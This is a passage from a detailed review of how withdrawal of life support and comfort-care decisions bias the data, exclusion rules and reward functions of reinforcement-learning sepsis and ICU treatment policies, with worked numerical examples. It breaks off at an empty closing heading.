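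*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In the first case, a patient who would have recovered dies because care stopped. In the second, a patient who would have died anyway dies sooner and in a different way. The record looks the same in both cases, so neither a doctor nor a program can use it to learn whether the prediction was right.

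In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) estimated how often patients could have recovered. They reviewed 1,431 patients who were comatose after resuscitation and later died at one American centre. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The rest died of organ failure or another arrest, some perhaps after less visible limits on treatment. Three or four experts studied each case, and each estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

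In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. That figure depends on the most optimistic expert and a low threshold. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in only 16% of cases, and all put it below 10% in 86%. The estimates can't be checked, because nobody knows what would have happened. The experts also knew that these patients had died, and had trained in a system where withdrawal is common.

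A comparison with similar patients who stayed on life support avoids relying on opinion. *Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury* describes such a study, part of the TRACK-TBI project on traumatic brain injury. The study matched patients who died after withdrawal with others who had a similar probability of withdrawal but continued treatment. The results suggested that a substantial proportion of those who died might have survived and regained partial independence within a year. Matching can only account for recorded characteristics, so this estimate would be too high if doctors withdrew treatment because of something they saw at the bedside but didn't record.

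Some prognoses are much more reliable than others. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study of a European guideline for coma after cardiac arrest. The guideline wrongly predicted a poor outcome in 0% of cases when any two types of test indicated one. That figure is convincing only to the extent that patients with poor results kept receiving treatment. In the article's own cohort, doctors also limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

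### How an accurate prediction can do harm

Prediction software can create the same problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. The hospital then adopts a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because their outlook is worse. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

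Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive. Without it, only 20 patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so 20 more patients die under the new rule. The usual measure of how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a better prediction than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Under the new rule, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model appears to have improved.

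van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for two groups of patients. If a treatment helps both groups and a hospital reserves it for the group with the better predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall. If the hospital previously treated everyone, the change harms the group that loses the treatment. The proof assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. It applies whether the model was accurate or inaccurate on the original data, so good accuracy beforehand offers no protection.

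*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, those patients' survival rates will never reflect improvements in the machine. The same would be true of vasopressors or ventilation if a policy had learned to withhold them.

### Patients' wishes and the limits of clinicians' knowledge

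*Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* notes that the patient's wishes also count, so a doubtful prognosis doesn't make withdrawal wrong. Elmer and colleagues likewise stress that families who believe recovery is possible can still properly choose withdrawal because of the likely quality of that recovery or the burden of further intensive care. They excluded patients whose treatment stopped solely because of an advance directive, since those decisions didn't need a prognosis. In most of their cases, even the most optimistic expert's estimate was far below 30%, the chance of survival that the median former patient in Donaldson's small study would have required.

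Communities differ in what they value, so variation between hospitals is also not proof of error. But a family's consent depends on what they are told. A family that agrees to stop treatment because a doctor says there is no chance might have decided differently if told that the chance was one in ten. Clinicians' decisions are therefore a better guide to what should happen to the patient in front of them than to what treatment could achieve in other patients. Clinicians have spoken to that patient's family, but a policy that imitates their decisions has no access to the conversation.

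### When a treatable state looks like a dead-end

Fatemi and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid copying clinicians. It looks for dead-ends, states from which no treatment can save the patient, so it relies on recorded deaths being evidence of what treatment could not prevent.

The method trains two networks without discounting future rewards. The D-network learns from the −1 penalty for death described earlier, so the negative of its Q-value is the lowest achievable probability of death after a treatment. The R-network learns from a reward of +1 for recovery and zero otherwise, so its Q-value is the highest achievable probability of recovery. A treatment gets a red flag if its Q-value is below −0.25 in the D-network and below 0.75 in the R-network. To flag a state, the researchers apply the same thresholds to the median Q-values across all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor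 doses.

The study used data from 19,611 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died, and tested the networks on patients held out from training. One day before death, more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died had a red flag, compared with 0.6% among survivors. At 48 hours, the method flagged 2.7% of the patients who later died and 0.2% of survivors.

A red flag can correspond to an estimated 74% chance of recovery, so it is far from proof of a dead-end. In a separate analysis of what happened around each patient's first flag, either red or the milder yellow, 77 of the 151 patients survived. Fatemi and colleagues say that clinicians should not interpret even red flags as exact dead-ends.

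Fatemi and colleagues count the last recorded point of a non-survivor's stay as death, and say that this includes cases where staff disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment. But the only actions in the model are doses of fluid and vasopressor, so it treats disconnecting a ventilator as something that happens to the patient, like a heart attack, rather than as a decision that could have gone differently.

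Suppose 80% of patients in some state would recover with the best treatment. The correct values are −0.20 and 0.80, so the state gets no red flag. Now suppose staff withdraw life support from one patient in ten, whatever the dose of fluid or vasopressor, and all of those patients die. Recovery falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The values become −0.28 and 0.72, and the state gets a red flag. The R-network is not an independent check, because it learns from the same outcomes.

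For a state to reach a value of −1, the mark of a true dead-end, staff would have to withdraw life support from every patient in it. That could happen if a unit always stopped treatment for patients with a certain combination of failing organs. The theorem would still be correct, but it would describe what happens under that practice and would not show that the patients were beyond help.

If staff stop the vasopressor as well, the deaths are associated with a dose of zero, and the method may mark stopping the drug as dangerous. This could explain some of the gap Fatemi and colleagues found between the treatments patients received and safer ones that seemed available. They argue that survivors and non-survivors were not inherently different, because their organ-failure scores and estimated values were very similar before the first flag, but patients with the same scores can still have different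 goals.

It is not known how much withdrawal affected the published flags. Fatemi and colleagues point to one patient as confirmation that dead-ends exist. The patient's estimated value dropped suddenly and never recovered, and the clinical notes mention low blood pressure, a need for intubation and a discussion of "comfort measures only". The low blood pressure and need for intubation support their reading, but the discussion suggests that a decision to stop treatment may also have helped determine the outcome.

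Data from Nyambod and colleagues suggest that the effect could be large. Among 878 patients with a comfort care order in the first 24 hours, a standard severity model predicted that 39.6% would die in hospital, but 74.1% did. Some of the excess probably reflects illness that the model didn't capture. Among patients under full treatment, 6.5% died, compared with a predicted 10.5%.

Fatemi and colleagues warn against using their flags to deny anyone treatment. If clinicians stopped treatment because of a flag, more patients in the flagged state would die, and a program retrained on the new records would flag that state with greater confidence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this would leave less data to learn from. To do this, researchers would first need to know which deaths followed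 a decision to stop treatment.

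## Removing or labelling patients whose treatment was limited

The AI Clinician's designers tried to identify the patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment and remove them before training. They reasoned, soundly, that clinicians treating these patients were no longer aiming for survival, so their decisions would put spurious actions into the learned policy. But the designers had to guess who these patients were from drug doses and the time of death, and removing patients partly because they died introduces another error.

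### The exclusion rule and the patients it misses

Under the published rule, treatment counted as withdrawn if the patient died within 24 hours of the end of data collection, had received a vasopressor at some point, and was no longer receiving one when collection ended. The designers explained that withdrawal often involves very sick patients on high doses, for whom doctors consider further treatment futile. In total, their exclusions, including those for missing data, removed 11.6% of the eligible sepsis patients in MIMIC-III.

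The rule depends on vasopressors, so it cannot detect a decision that involved only other treatments. If staff remove the breathing tube of a patient who never had a vasopressor, the record stays in the data. Of the admissions the designers kept, 55% involved mechanical ventilation during the 72 hours of data and only 35% involved vasopressors. Ramazzotti and colleagues tracked the use and duration of both treatments in their study of dying patients in the same database.

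The rule also misses patients whose families agreed to no further dose increases, if the infusion was still running at the end. It misses those who died more than a day after data collection ended, and those who survived a limit on treatment, as one in five did in Ethicus-2. When Komorowski and colleagues discussed the patient with ten hours of barely treated low blood pressure, they said they were not claiming to have excluded such patients from their data.

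Many later studies don't use the original code. Jayakumar Subramanian and Taylor Killian wrote a Python version, Microsoft's *mimic sepsis*, which fixes numerous bugs. Its documentation reports a point-by-point check that it generates the same data as the original before missing values are filled in. But the rule in its script, *sepsis cohort*, differs from the published one. It removes a patient who meets all of these conditions:

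- The patient died within 90 days.
- The record has fewer than 20 four-hour blocks.
- The highest vasopressor dose in the last block is zero.
- The highest dose in the whole record is above 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute.
- The SOFA score in the last block is at least half its peak.

This version has no 24-hour limit on the time of death, so it could remove a patient who came off norepinephrine, left hospital with failing kidneys and died two months later. It keeps a dying patient whose dose never passed 0.3. It also keeps a patient who dies in the same four-hour block that staff turn off the infusion, because the highest dose in that block is not zero. Those rapid deaths are probably among the clearest cases of withdrawal.

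A second step in the script removes some of them. It excludes patients who died in intensive care, or within 48 hours of leaving it, if their record ended less than 24 hours before death or discharge. This applies whether or not they ever received a vasopressor, so it also removes patients who died despite full treatment.

### Why selecting on death is hazardous

The earlier example had 1,000 patients in one recorded state and a vasopressor with no effect. Of the 440 patients who did not receive the drug at this step, about 26 survived and 414 died. Suppose that all 440 had received it earlier, that their records end here, and that the deaths came within a day. The published rule then deletes all the deaths in this group and keeps all the survivors, so apparent survival without the drug rises to 100%. Survival among the 560 patients still on the drug remains 29%, because the rule doesn't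 affect them. The drug's apparent effect on survival therefore changes from an increase of 23 percentage points to a decrease of 71.

In practice only some of the deaths would meet the rule's conditions, and the result depends heavily on how many do:

| Share of deaths without the drug that the rule deletes | Apparent survival without the drug | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 23 more survivors per 100 |
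| 50% | 11.0% | 18 more survivors per 100 |
| 85% | 29.2% | Almost none |
| 100% | 100% | 71 fewer survivors per 100 |

At 85% the estimate is nearly right because the errors cancel, but a researcher who doesn't know patients' goals can't tell that this has happened.

The rule can also distort the estimated effects of decisions made days earlier, because it deletes a patient's whole record. Suppose one of two groups of 100 equally sick patients receives vasopressors, and that in each group 60 patients survive and 30 of the 40 deaths follow a decision to stop life support. In the vasopressor group, staff turn off the drug, so the rule deletes those 30 patients' records and survival appears to be 60 out of 70, or 86%. In the other group, staff remove the ventilator and the rule deletes no records, so survival stays at 60% and starting vasopressors appears to save 26 patients in every 100.

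The same rule can therefore make stopping a vasopressor look safe and starting one look beneficial. In its test data from other hospitals, the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians gave them 17% of the time. Deleted failures could have contributed to that difference, but so could a real benefit or any of the distortions already described.

Removing patients by their recorded goal avoids the problem in this example. Without the 400 comfort care patients, 162 of the 540 patients who received the drug survive, as do 18 of the 60 who did not receive it. Both rates are 30%, which is correct. This method works because the goal was set before the decision about the drug, and because the researcher removes comfort care patients whether they lived or died.

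A 2025 registry study of septic shock, *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock*, excluded patients in roughly this way. It left out anyone with a treatment limitation other than a do-not-resuscitate order. Keeping patients who had only that order is sensible because it does not restrict vasopressors. The study also left out patients whom doctors expected to live less than 48 hours. Although this criterion depends on a prognosis, it does not depend on whether the patient later died.

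### What later sepsis studies did

Later studies often, but not always, repeated the AI Clinician's exclusion. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the AI Clinician's procedure for 19,418 MIMIC-III patients and excludes admissions in which doctors withdrew treatment. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) ran the Python code directly, so its data would have gone through both of the script's filters.

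That study describes the Python code as the code used in the dead-ends research by Fatemi and colleagues, who include Subramanian and Killian. If the dead-ends research used the same filters, its data still included some patients with changing goals of care, including the one whose notes mention a discussion of "comfort measures only".

*MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) presents a public dataset of 35,239 patients from the newer MIMIC-IV. It excludes people who died shortly after admission to intensive care, as possible cases of withdrawal. This test is weaker than the original because it is not based on treatment. Many early deaths come from overwhelming infection despite full treatment, so the exclusion also removes the cases in which treatment failed fastest. Patients whose life support was withdrawn later in the stay remain in the data.

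Other studies list no exclusion for withdrawal of life support. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) selected 6,188 MIMIC-IV patients by age, sepsis, type of unit and a stay of at least 12 hours. The 2022 study by Nanayakkara and colleagues also lists no such exclusion. Results from these studies are hard to compare with results from studies that excluded patients for withdrawal, because the cohorts differ mainly in which dying patients they include.

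The exclusion probably also shaped ICU-Sepsis, a simulator for testing learning algorithms. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) describe building it from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. They refer anyone who wants to reproduce it to the AI Clinician's code or the Python version. They don't mention withdrawal, so the exclusion's effect on the simulator is an inference from the code. Users cannot restore any deleted patients, because the simulator consists of transition probabilities between 716 states for each of 25 actions.

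Choudhary and colleagues found that rare actions could make the simulator far too optimistic. When they allowed actions that occurred only slightly more than five times in a state, the best policy achieved 96% survival, compared with 77% in the data. Raising the threshold to 20 reduced this to 88%. They suspect the algorithms were exploiting rare actions that had turned out well by chance. Deleting deaths could also make actions look better than they are, for example in states where very sick patients have just come off vasopressors. A higher threshold would not fix this if the action was common. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing any medical conclusions from the simulator.

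*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a prominent recent study of vasopressor policy, used data on 14,453 patients to learn when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to norepinephrine. Neither its cohort criteria nor the patient features it describes include code status. It also handles the end of the record differently, cutting each one when the patient left intensive care, after 120 hours, or after 12 hours off norepinephrine, which it defines as recovery from shock. A patient who lived for 12 hours after staff stopped norepinephrine for comfort would also meet that definition.

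In the external hospitals, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). But a patient whose family has declined further escalation is unlikely to receive a second vasopressor and likely to die, which would also associate matching the rule with lower mortality.

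One of Kalimouttou and colleagues' checks for hidden confounding was the *E-value*, the smallest association that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and death to explain the result away. When an outcome is this common, the risk ratio is usually approximated by the square root of the odds ratio. That square root is 0.90 here, which inverts to 1.11, so the E-value is 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11), or about 1.46. In the data of Nyambod and colleagues, patients with early comfort care orders died 1.9 times as often as their severity predicted, and such an order should affect the use of vasopressin even more strongly. Limits on treatment could therefore explain the result if enough patients had them.

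Another check used an outcome that vasopressin should not affect, namely whether death fell in an odd or even time block. This can reveal some faults in an analysis, but a family's decision to limit treatment should not affect that outcome either, so the check could not detect its influence. A separate analysis included only patients for whom the model recommended vasopressin and who received it. That is more useful here, because few of them would have had an agreement against escalation when they got the drug.

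### Three ways to use a recorded goal

If the records show when each patient's goal changed, a researcher can include the goal in the patient's state instead of inferring it from deaths. The program then estimates survival separately for patients under full treatment and patients on comfort care. In the example, it would find that the drug makes no difference to survival in either group.

This approach estimates which treatment gives a patient with the present goal the best chance of survival, if later changes of goal follow the pattern in the records. If a patient under full treatment gets worse, moves to comfort care on the third day and dies, the death counts against the treatment given on the first day. That is fair if the treatment made the patient worse, but the estimate also depends on how soon the hospital's doctors tend to move patients to comfort care. For example, a treatment that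 takes five days to work will look poor in a unit that usually stops treatment after three.

The estimate assumes that the recorded goal was correct when clinicians chose the treatment, and that the state includes everything else that influenced both the choice and survival. Severity is one such influence, as the earlier example of sicker and less sick patients showed. Splitting patients by goal also makes the groups smaller. In the example, only 20 comfort care patients received the drug and only 60 full-treatment patients went without it, so the estimates for them would be much less precise.

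A second use is to end the record when the goal of care changes and treat the change as an outcome alongside death and discharge. The researcher can then ask how each treatment affects the chances of surviving, of dying under full treatment and of moving to comfort care. This requires no guess about what would have happened if full treatment had continued. But a program that chooses treatments needs a single value for each outcome, so someone has to decide what value to give a change of goal.

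Suppose that under treatment A, 60% of patients survive, 10% die under full treatment and 30% move to comfort care. Under treatment B the figures are 62%, 28% and 10%. If survival scores +100, death −100 and a move to comfort care v, then A averages 50 + 0.3v and B averages 34 + 0.1v. If v is zero, A is better by 16 points. If v is −100, the same as death, B is better by 4. The two are equal when v is −80, and the records don't show whether v should be above or below that. A strongly negative v also treats the choice of comfort care as a harm and trains the program to avoid situations in which families make it.

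The remaining option is *censoring*, which means ending follow-up at the change of goal without recording an outcome. The analyst then gives more weight to similar patients who stayed under full treatment, so that they stand in for those who left. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the chances that a patient with the same history would change goals at each step, the weight of a patient who has stayed under full treatment is

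W = 1 / [(1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …]

This estimates what survival would have been if every patient had continued full treatment. The estimate is useful to a patient who wants full treatment and expects to keep wanting it, but it doesn't describe survival in real hospitals, where some patients' treatment is limited.

Suppose 100 patients start out under full treatment on the same dose. Half of them stabilise, and 40 of these survive. The other 50 develop failing organs. Forty of them move to comfort care and die, while ten continue full treatment and two of those survive. Actual survival is 42%. Dropping the 40 comfort care patients leaves 42 survivors out of 60, or 70%, which is far too high because the dropped patients were among the sickest. Patients with failing organs had a 0.8 chance of a change of goal and so a 0.2 chance of continuing, which gives each of the ten who continued a weight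 of 5. Those ten then represent 50 patients with 10 survivors. Adding the 40 survivors who stabilised gives 50 out of 100, an estimated survival of 50%.

In a model built from transition counts, such as the AI Clinician's, a programmer can make the same correction by leaving out only the step at which the goal changes and keeping the patient's earlier steps. Half of the patients in the model then still develop failing organs. Deleting the whole record of anyone who ever moves to comfort care gives 70% again. Using a recorded goal can therefore cause the same kind of error as the AI Clinician's rule if the researcher removes patients because of a later decision.

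A patient's eventual status is also a poor label for the whole stay. *Timing is everything*, a study of do-not-resuscitate orders, calls an order "early" if it came before intensive care or within the first 48 hours of it, and "late" if it came afterwards. Everyone with a late order had, by definition, survived for 48 hours. A program that received this label from the first hour would learn that nobody in the group dies in the first two days, whatever the treatment.

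Censoring with weights assumes that patients who changed goals would otherwise have done as well as patients with the same recorded history who did not. This is doubtful in intensive care, where goals often change when treatment is failing. *Practice and Predictors of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders in a Tertiary-Care Intensive Care Unit* describes 24,790 patients in Saudi Arabia, of whom 13% received a do-not-resuscitate order. Their median score on APACHE II, a severity scale, was 28, compared with 19 for the others. More of them also received mechanical ventilation (83% against 55%) and dialysis or a similar treatment (30% against 13%).

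Weighting can adjust for recorded differences like these, but not for what a doctor notices at the bedside and doesn't write down. If the 40 patients in the example who moved to comfort care would have had a 5% chance of survival under full treatment, rather than the 20% of those who continued, the correct answer is 44%, and the weighted estimate of 50% is too high.

The method also works only if some patients in every situation continue full treatment. If only one of the 50 patients with failing organs had continued, that patient would have a weight of 50, and the result would depend on whether that patient lived. If none had continued, the records could not be used to estimate how such patients fare under full treatment.

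### What the databases record

Both MIMIC databases contain timestamped code status entries. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* collected them from MIMIC-IV for patients with brain haemorrhage, covering the first 24 hours of intensive care and later changes up to discharge. It sorted patients into two groups, full code and limitation, the latter meaning an order against resuscitation or intubation. This grouping suits a study of resuscitation decisions but is too coarse for a vasopressor policy, because neither order limits vasopressors.

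The hospital that supplies MIMIC has more specific orders. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* used its records from 2019 and 2020 to distinguish three groups of patients: those who were not to have resuscitation but could have a breathing tube, those who were to have neither, and those on comfort measures only. The study used the last order before death. A program that learns from every step would need each change in a patient's orders, including for patients who survived.

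*Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* lists four options at Stanford: full code, partial code, do-not-resuscitate and comfort care. Partial code covers specific limits, such as no intubation or no chest compressions. No category at either hospital corresponds directly to an agreement to continue a vasopressor without raising the dose, though such an agreement would directly affect the decisions a vasopressor policy makes.

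The eICU database, which covers 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, stores limits on care in its care-plan records. A researcher could compare policies learned from hospitals with different customs, but documentation probably varies between hospitals too. A unit with no recorded limits, of the kind Nyambod and colleagues found, may have treated everyone fully, or its staff may have recorded the limits elsewhere.

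Missing entries are especially hard to interpret because the default is usually full treatment. At Stanford, a patient is full code unless a doctor signs a different order. The data look the same for a patient who chose full treatment, a patient nobody has asked, and a patient whose family has agreed to comfort care but whose doctor hasn't yet entered the order.

Even a small number of such errors matters. The next table returns to the 1,000 patients and assumes that a certain share of those on comfort care appear in the data as full treatment. It shows what a researcher would find in the group labelled full treatment, where the drug still has no effect:

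| Comfort care patients labelled as full treatment | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Lives the drug appears to save per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 1% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 2 |
| 5% | 29.9% | 23.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 29.9% | 19.1% | 11 |
| 20% | 29.8% | 14.4% | 15 |
| All | 29.0% | 5.8% | 23 |

Finding 90% of the comfort care patients removes only about half of the false benefit. The 40 patients missed are few compared with the 600 under full treatment, but 38 of them did not receive the drug, and only 60 of the full-treatment patients went without it. Labelling errors do the most damage where clinicians give the drug to nearly all full-treatment patients, because a patient without the drug is then quite likely to be mislabelled.

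A late order has the same effect as a missing one until somebody enters it. With four-hour steps, an order entered a few hours after the conversation can put the first withdrawn dose in the wrong group. Treatment may also be limited after the record ends. In the Saudi study, the median time to a do-not-resuscitate decision was three days, and for a quarter of the patients it was ten days or more. A 72-hour record would show many of these patients as full code throughout, although a later decision may have affected whether they were alive at day 90.

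### Finding goals in clinical notes

Clinical notes can fill some of these gaps, because doctors often describe a family meeting before they change an order. The two researchers who read the MIMIC-IV brain haemorrhage records searched for terms such as "code status", "DNR" and "full code". Reading notes by hand is practical for one uncommon condition but not for tens of thousands of sepsis patients. Searching only for fixed terms is faster, but would miss a note that the family "wants him to be peaceful now".

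Language models can read notes on that scale and recognise such phrases. For a treatment policy, however, the model has to extract the decision, the treatments it covers and the time it took effect, as well as detect that goals were discussed. A family may meet the doctors and ask them to continue all treatment, and labelling that patient as comfort care would be an error.

The table of missing entries indicates how accurate the labels must be. If the notes were the only source of labels, a model that finds 90% of comfort care decisions would still leave an apparent benefit of 11 lives per 100. Wrongly labelling full-treatment patients as comfort care does less harm to estimates for full treatment. If the model mislabels a random 5% of them, survival among the rest is still 30% with or without the drug.

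The same errors seriously distort the results for the comfort care group. Those recorded as receiving the drug would include 20 patients who really were on comfort care and 27 mislabelled patients, who had much better survival. Apparent survival would rise to 18% with the drug but stay near 2% without it. A researcher would conclude that vasopressors save 16 in every 100 comfort care patients. An overall accuracy score could hide this problem, so researchers need to report both kinds of error separately for patients who did and did not receive the drug.

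A discharge summary or a note about a death may give the clearest account of what a family decided, but its author already knew the outcome. A model given the whole record may find treatment limits more easily in patients who died, simply because staff wrote more about the end of their lives. Removing the patients it finds would then select on death again. To avoid this, a researcher could restrict the model to notes written before each treatment decision, and have clinicians check a sample that includes survivors and patients for whom the model found no limits.

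### The same objective with better labels

Accurate labels can remove confounding from unrecorded goals, but a program rewarded only for survival will still recommend any treatment that raises the chance of survival. If a vasopressor actually raised the survival of comfort care patients from 2% to 3%, the program would recommend it for all 400 of them. Four more would survive, but all 400 would receive a treatment that they or their families had agreed to stop.

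Excluding these patients from the training data doesn't solve this either, because the program then learns what is best for patients under full treatment and recommends it to anyone with the same measurements.

A hospital could use the label to switch off the recommendations for patients on comfort care, or to cap the dose for those whose families have agreed not to increase it further. Either use would need a correct, up-to-date code status. Neither would help a patient who wants treatment to continue only while there is a reasonable prospect of going home. To account for that preference, the designer has to change the reward.

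## Replacing or supplementing the survival reward

Researchers have tried many alternatives to a reward for survival alone, but rarely to account for patients' goals. Most of the alternatives give the program more frequent feedback, because a single reward at the end of a record makes it hard to learn which decisions mattered. Nanayakkara's survival objective changes how the program discounts the future but still rewards only survival. To serve a patient whose goal is comfort, researchers would have to change which outcomes the reward counts.

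### Rewards for better measurements

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) introduced the kind of reward that Nanayakkara and colleagues' agents later received. The reward adds 15 points for survival, subtracts 15 for death, and gives small gains and losses for changes in the SOFA score. It also subtracts points when lactate rises and adds them when lactate falls. The designers limited the effect of lactate so that the smaller rewards would not outweigh the reward for survival or death. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses much the same reward and also subtracts 10 points for violations of sepsis guidelines.

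This design works no better than a survival reward for a patient on comfort care. When staff stop a vasopressor, organ function worsens and lactate may rise, so the program loses points before the patient dies and 15 more at death. It loses another 10 if the guideline penalty covers untreated low blood pressure.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the final reward altogether. They trained a network to predict the probability of death, f, from a patient's current measurements. The reward for each four-hour step is the fall in the log-odds of death:

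r = log[f(o) / (1 − f(o))] − log[f(o′) / (1 − f(o′))]

Here o is the current set of measurements and o′ is the next. (The printed equation has an extra factor of f(o′), which does not fit the description in the text.) A fall in predicted risk from 50% to 40% gives a reward of 0.41, and a rise from 70% to 95% gives a reward of −2.10.

Without a discount, the terms for successive steps cancel, and the total is the log-odds at the start minus the log-odds at the end. The program therefore gets credit for a low predicted risk at the end of the record, whether or not the patient lives. In a dead-end, all treatments earn the same survival reward, but this reward is higher for treatments that produce better measurements. For example, if a patient will die with or without a vasopressor, but the drug keeps the predicted risk at 70% until the heart stops and the risk would reach 95% without it, giving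 the drug scores 2.1 points more.

In a test on 15,415 MIMIC-III patients, the deep learning policy recommended medium to high doses of both fluid and vasopressor 70% more often than clinicians gave them, and the maximum of both about 3.8 times as often. The reward may not be the cause, since Peng and colleagues warned of errors in the network, and a similar reward in Liu and colleagues' study led to less treatment. A second policy, which copied the treatment of similar patients who had survived, recommended far fewer vasopressors than clinicians gave.

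Designers can add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. If Φ(s) is any score for the patient's state that is zero once the record ends, they can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the survival reward at each step. Over the whole record, these terms cancel except for a constant that no treatment can affect. Riachi and colleagues point out that Peng's reward does not have this form and might therefore change the learned policy. Neither kind of reward helps a patient on comfort care, because rewards of this form speed up learning but lead to the same recommendations as the survival reward, and other intermediate rewards replace survival with better measurements as the goal.

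### Using mortality to choose the reward

*medR*, released in February 2026, keeps mortality out of the reward and includes a cost for treatment:

r = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ is a health score that rises as measurements approach normal. It gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as the stay goes on. C(a) is the cost of treatment a, weighted by λ.

A language model selects the measurements, clinicians check the selection, and the model then writes several candidate reward functions as code. The researchers score each candidate on three criteria: it should give higher totals to patients who survived with stable SOFA scores, give little credit for decisions based on old data, and favour improvement achieved with little treatment. They choose the candidate that best balances the three.

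The sepsis policies were trained on data from 7,501 MIMIC-IV patients. The medR policy had an estimated value of −12.4, compared with −45.3 for a policy trained on survival alone and −54.5 for the clinicians. These values are in units of another reward written by a language model, so they don't show that more patients would live. A policy trained on a simpler reward based only on SOFA scored −13.1, with a margin of error that overlapped medR's. Policies trained on the standard rewards tended to recommend higher doses than medR.

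The treatment cost resembles the penalty for burden that a survival reward lacks, but it is the same for every patient. Over a whole record, all the health scores cancel except the first and last, so the program weighs the final score against the total treatment cost. Suppose continuing norepinephrine raises the final score by 0.2 after discounting and adds 0.3 to the treatment cost. Stopping then earns the higher reward, which may be right for a patient on comfort care. But stopping also earns the higher reward for a patient under full treatment, even if the drug offers a small chance of survival, because death carries no separate penalty. If continuing added only 0.1 to the treatment cost, it would earn the higher reward for both patients.

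Mortality still influences the objective through the choice of reward function. A candidate function that gave high totals for well-managed comfort care would correlate poorly with survival, because most of those patients die, so the researchers would be less likely to choose it.

### Rewarding pain relief

Comfort care aims to relieve pain, so a reward for less pain comes closer to its purpose. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two policies on data from 47,144 MIMIC-IV stays. Each policy recommends hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative: propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The reward for each hour is

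r = −w_p × (pain score / maximum score) / T − w_m × m

T is the length of the stay in hours. At the last hour, m is 1 if the patient had died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. The weight w_m is 0 for the pain-only policy and ten times w_p for the joint policy.

The researchers then measured how closely clinicians' doses matched each policy in patients held out from training. A closer match was associated with higher mortality for the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119) and lower mortality for the joint policy (−0.316). A closer match with either policy was associated with less reported pain. In patients with more chronic illnesses, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol, and the joint policy did the reverse. Romero-Hernández and Camara see this as evidence that rewarding only a short-term goal can be dangerous.

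Comfort care could produce the same correlations. Staff often give dying patients opioids for pain and breathlessness, and those patients die because of their illness and the withdrawal of life support. A pain-only policy may learn from their records that opioids go with low pain scores and so copy the treatment of people who die. A policy with a heavy penalty for death will learn to avoid the same doses.

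A small number of such patients could produce a correlation between a close match and death. Suppose that 1,900 of 2,000 patients are under full treatment, that 10% of them die whatever drugs they receive, and that clinicians' doses closely match the pain-only policy in half of them. The other 100 are on comfort care, all receive doses that closely match the policy, and all die. Among the 1,050 patients with a close match, 195 die, compared with 95 of the other 950. The correlation is 0.12, even though the drugs caused none of the deaths.

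The study does not account for this possibility. It does not mention comfort care, withdrawal of treatment or code status, and none of them is among its 22 hourly variables. It does acknowledge that clinicians' reasons for choosing a drug could have confounded the results. Opioids may still have harmed some patients, and the sickest patients may have received more of them for reasons other than comfort care. Repeating the analysis without patients on comfort care would show how much of the correlation remains.

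The joint policy could also be wrong for a dying patient. If we ignore the discount, its reward gives a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of death the same weight as a rise in pain of a tenth of the scale throughout the stay. Because the formula divides pain by the length of the stay, six hours of the worst possible pain at the end of a ten-day stay count the same as a rise of 0.25 percentage points in the risk of death. The pain-only policy avoids that trade-off but relies on reported pain, and a patient too sedated to report pain may still be in distress.

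### Inferring the reward from clinicians' decisions

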